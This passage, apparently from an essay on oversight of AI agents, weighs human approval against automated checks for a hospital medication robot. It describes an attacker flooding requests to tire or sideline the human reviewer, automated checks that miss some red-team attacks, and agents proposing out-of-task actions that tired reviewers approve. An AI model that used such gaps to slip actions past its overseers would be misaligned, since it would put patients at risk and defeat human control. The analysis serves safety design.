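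An attacker could also send a burst of trivial requests to force the pharmacist off duty. To guard against this, HEM raises an alert instead of enforcing the rest period if more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. But at the hospital, nearly every request comes through a single fleet planner, so the pharmacist might never get a rest period. In HEM's own example, one purchasing agent sent all 47 requests. If it did so in one session, this rule would cancel the rest period that the example describes.

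It is also unclear how much a rest would help. If it made Anthropic's tired testers as alert as fresh ones, they would catch 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 5%. The hospital would do better to rotate staff well before the 50th request, at times it chooses, when someone can take over.

### Replacing some approvals with automated checks

The case for letting software decide is fairly strong where the software can establish the relevant facts. Anthropic's check was as effective late in a session as at the start, and it doesn't keep a robot waiting for a pharmacist. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the automated check. (Users chose their own setting and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the trial.)

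Yan's experiment suggests the same thing. The screening model sent participants all seven out-of-task actions, along with three of the 11 required ones. Although the model had caught the out-of-task actions, participants approved them 46% of the time.

Critics reply that automated checks have blind spots. Anthropic's check missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for physical actions, and the evidence on whether models recognise hazards while operating a robot is much worse. A blind spot in shared software also affects every robot in the fleet, while an inattentive pharmacist affects only the requests they review.

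Nobody can hold software to account, which is the other objection, but a person can answer for the decision to use it. The pharmacy lead can sign the rule that robots refuse expired drugs, and explain it afterwards. This seems fairer than recording the name of a nurse who had three seconds to decide, which creates a moral crumple zone. *Unless* argues similarly for boundaries that somebody sets in advance, with time to think.

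Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in a trial caught one in seven dangerous commands. Sitting down to review a major change is quite different from answering a prompt in the middle of other work.

For the ward robot, software should be able to refuse a dose by itself when the drug is out of date, the dose exceeds a fixed limit or the wristband doesn't match. A wrong refusal usually causes a delay, but staff can get urgent medicines from the stock cupboard. Software can also approve harmless actions, such as straightening a pillow. It shouldn't approve a medicine after a wristband mismatch, because it can't verify who is in the bed. If somebody wants to overrule a refusal, the request should go to someone other than the person who asked for the drawer.
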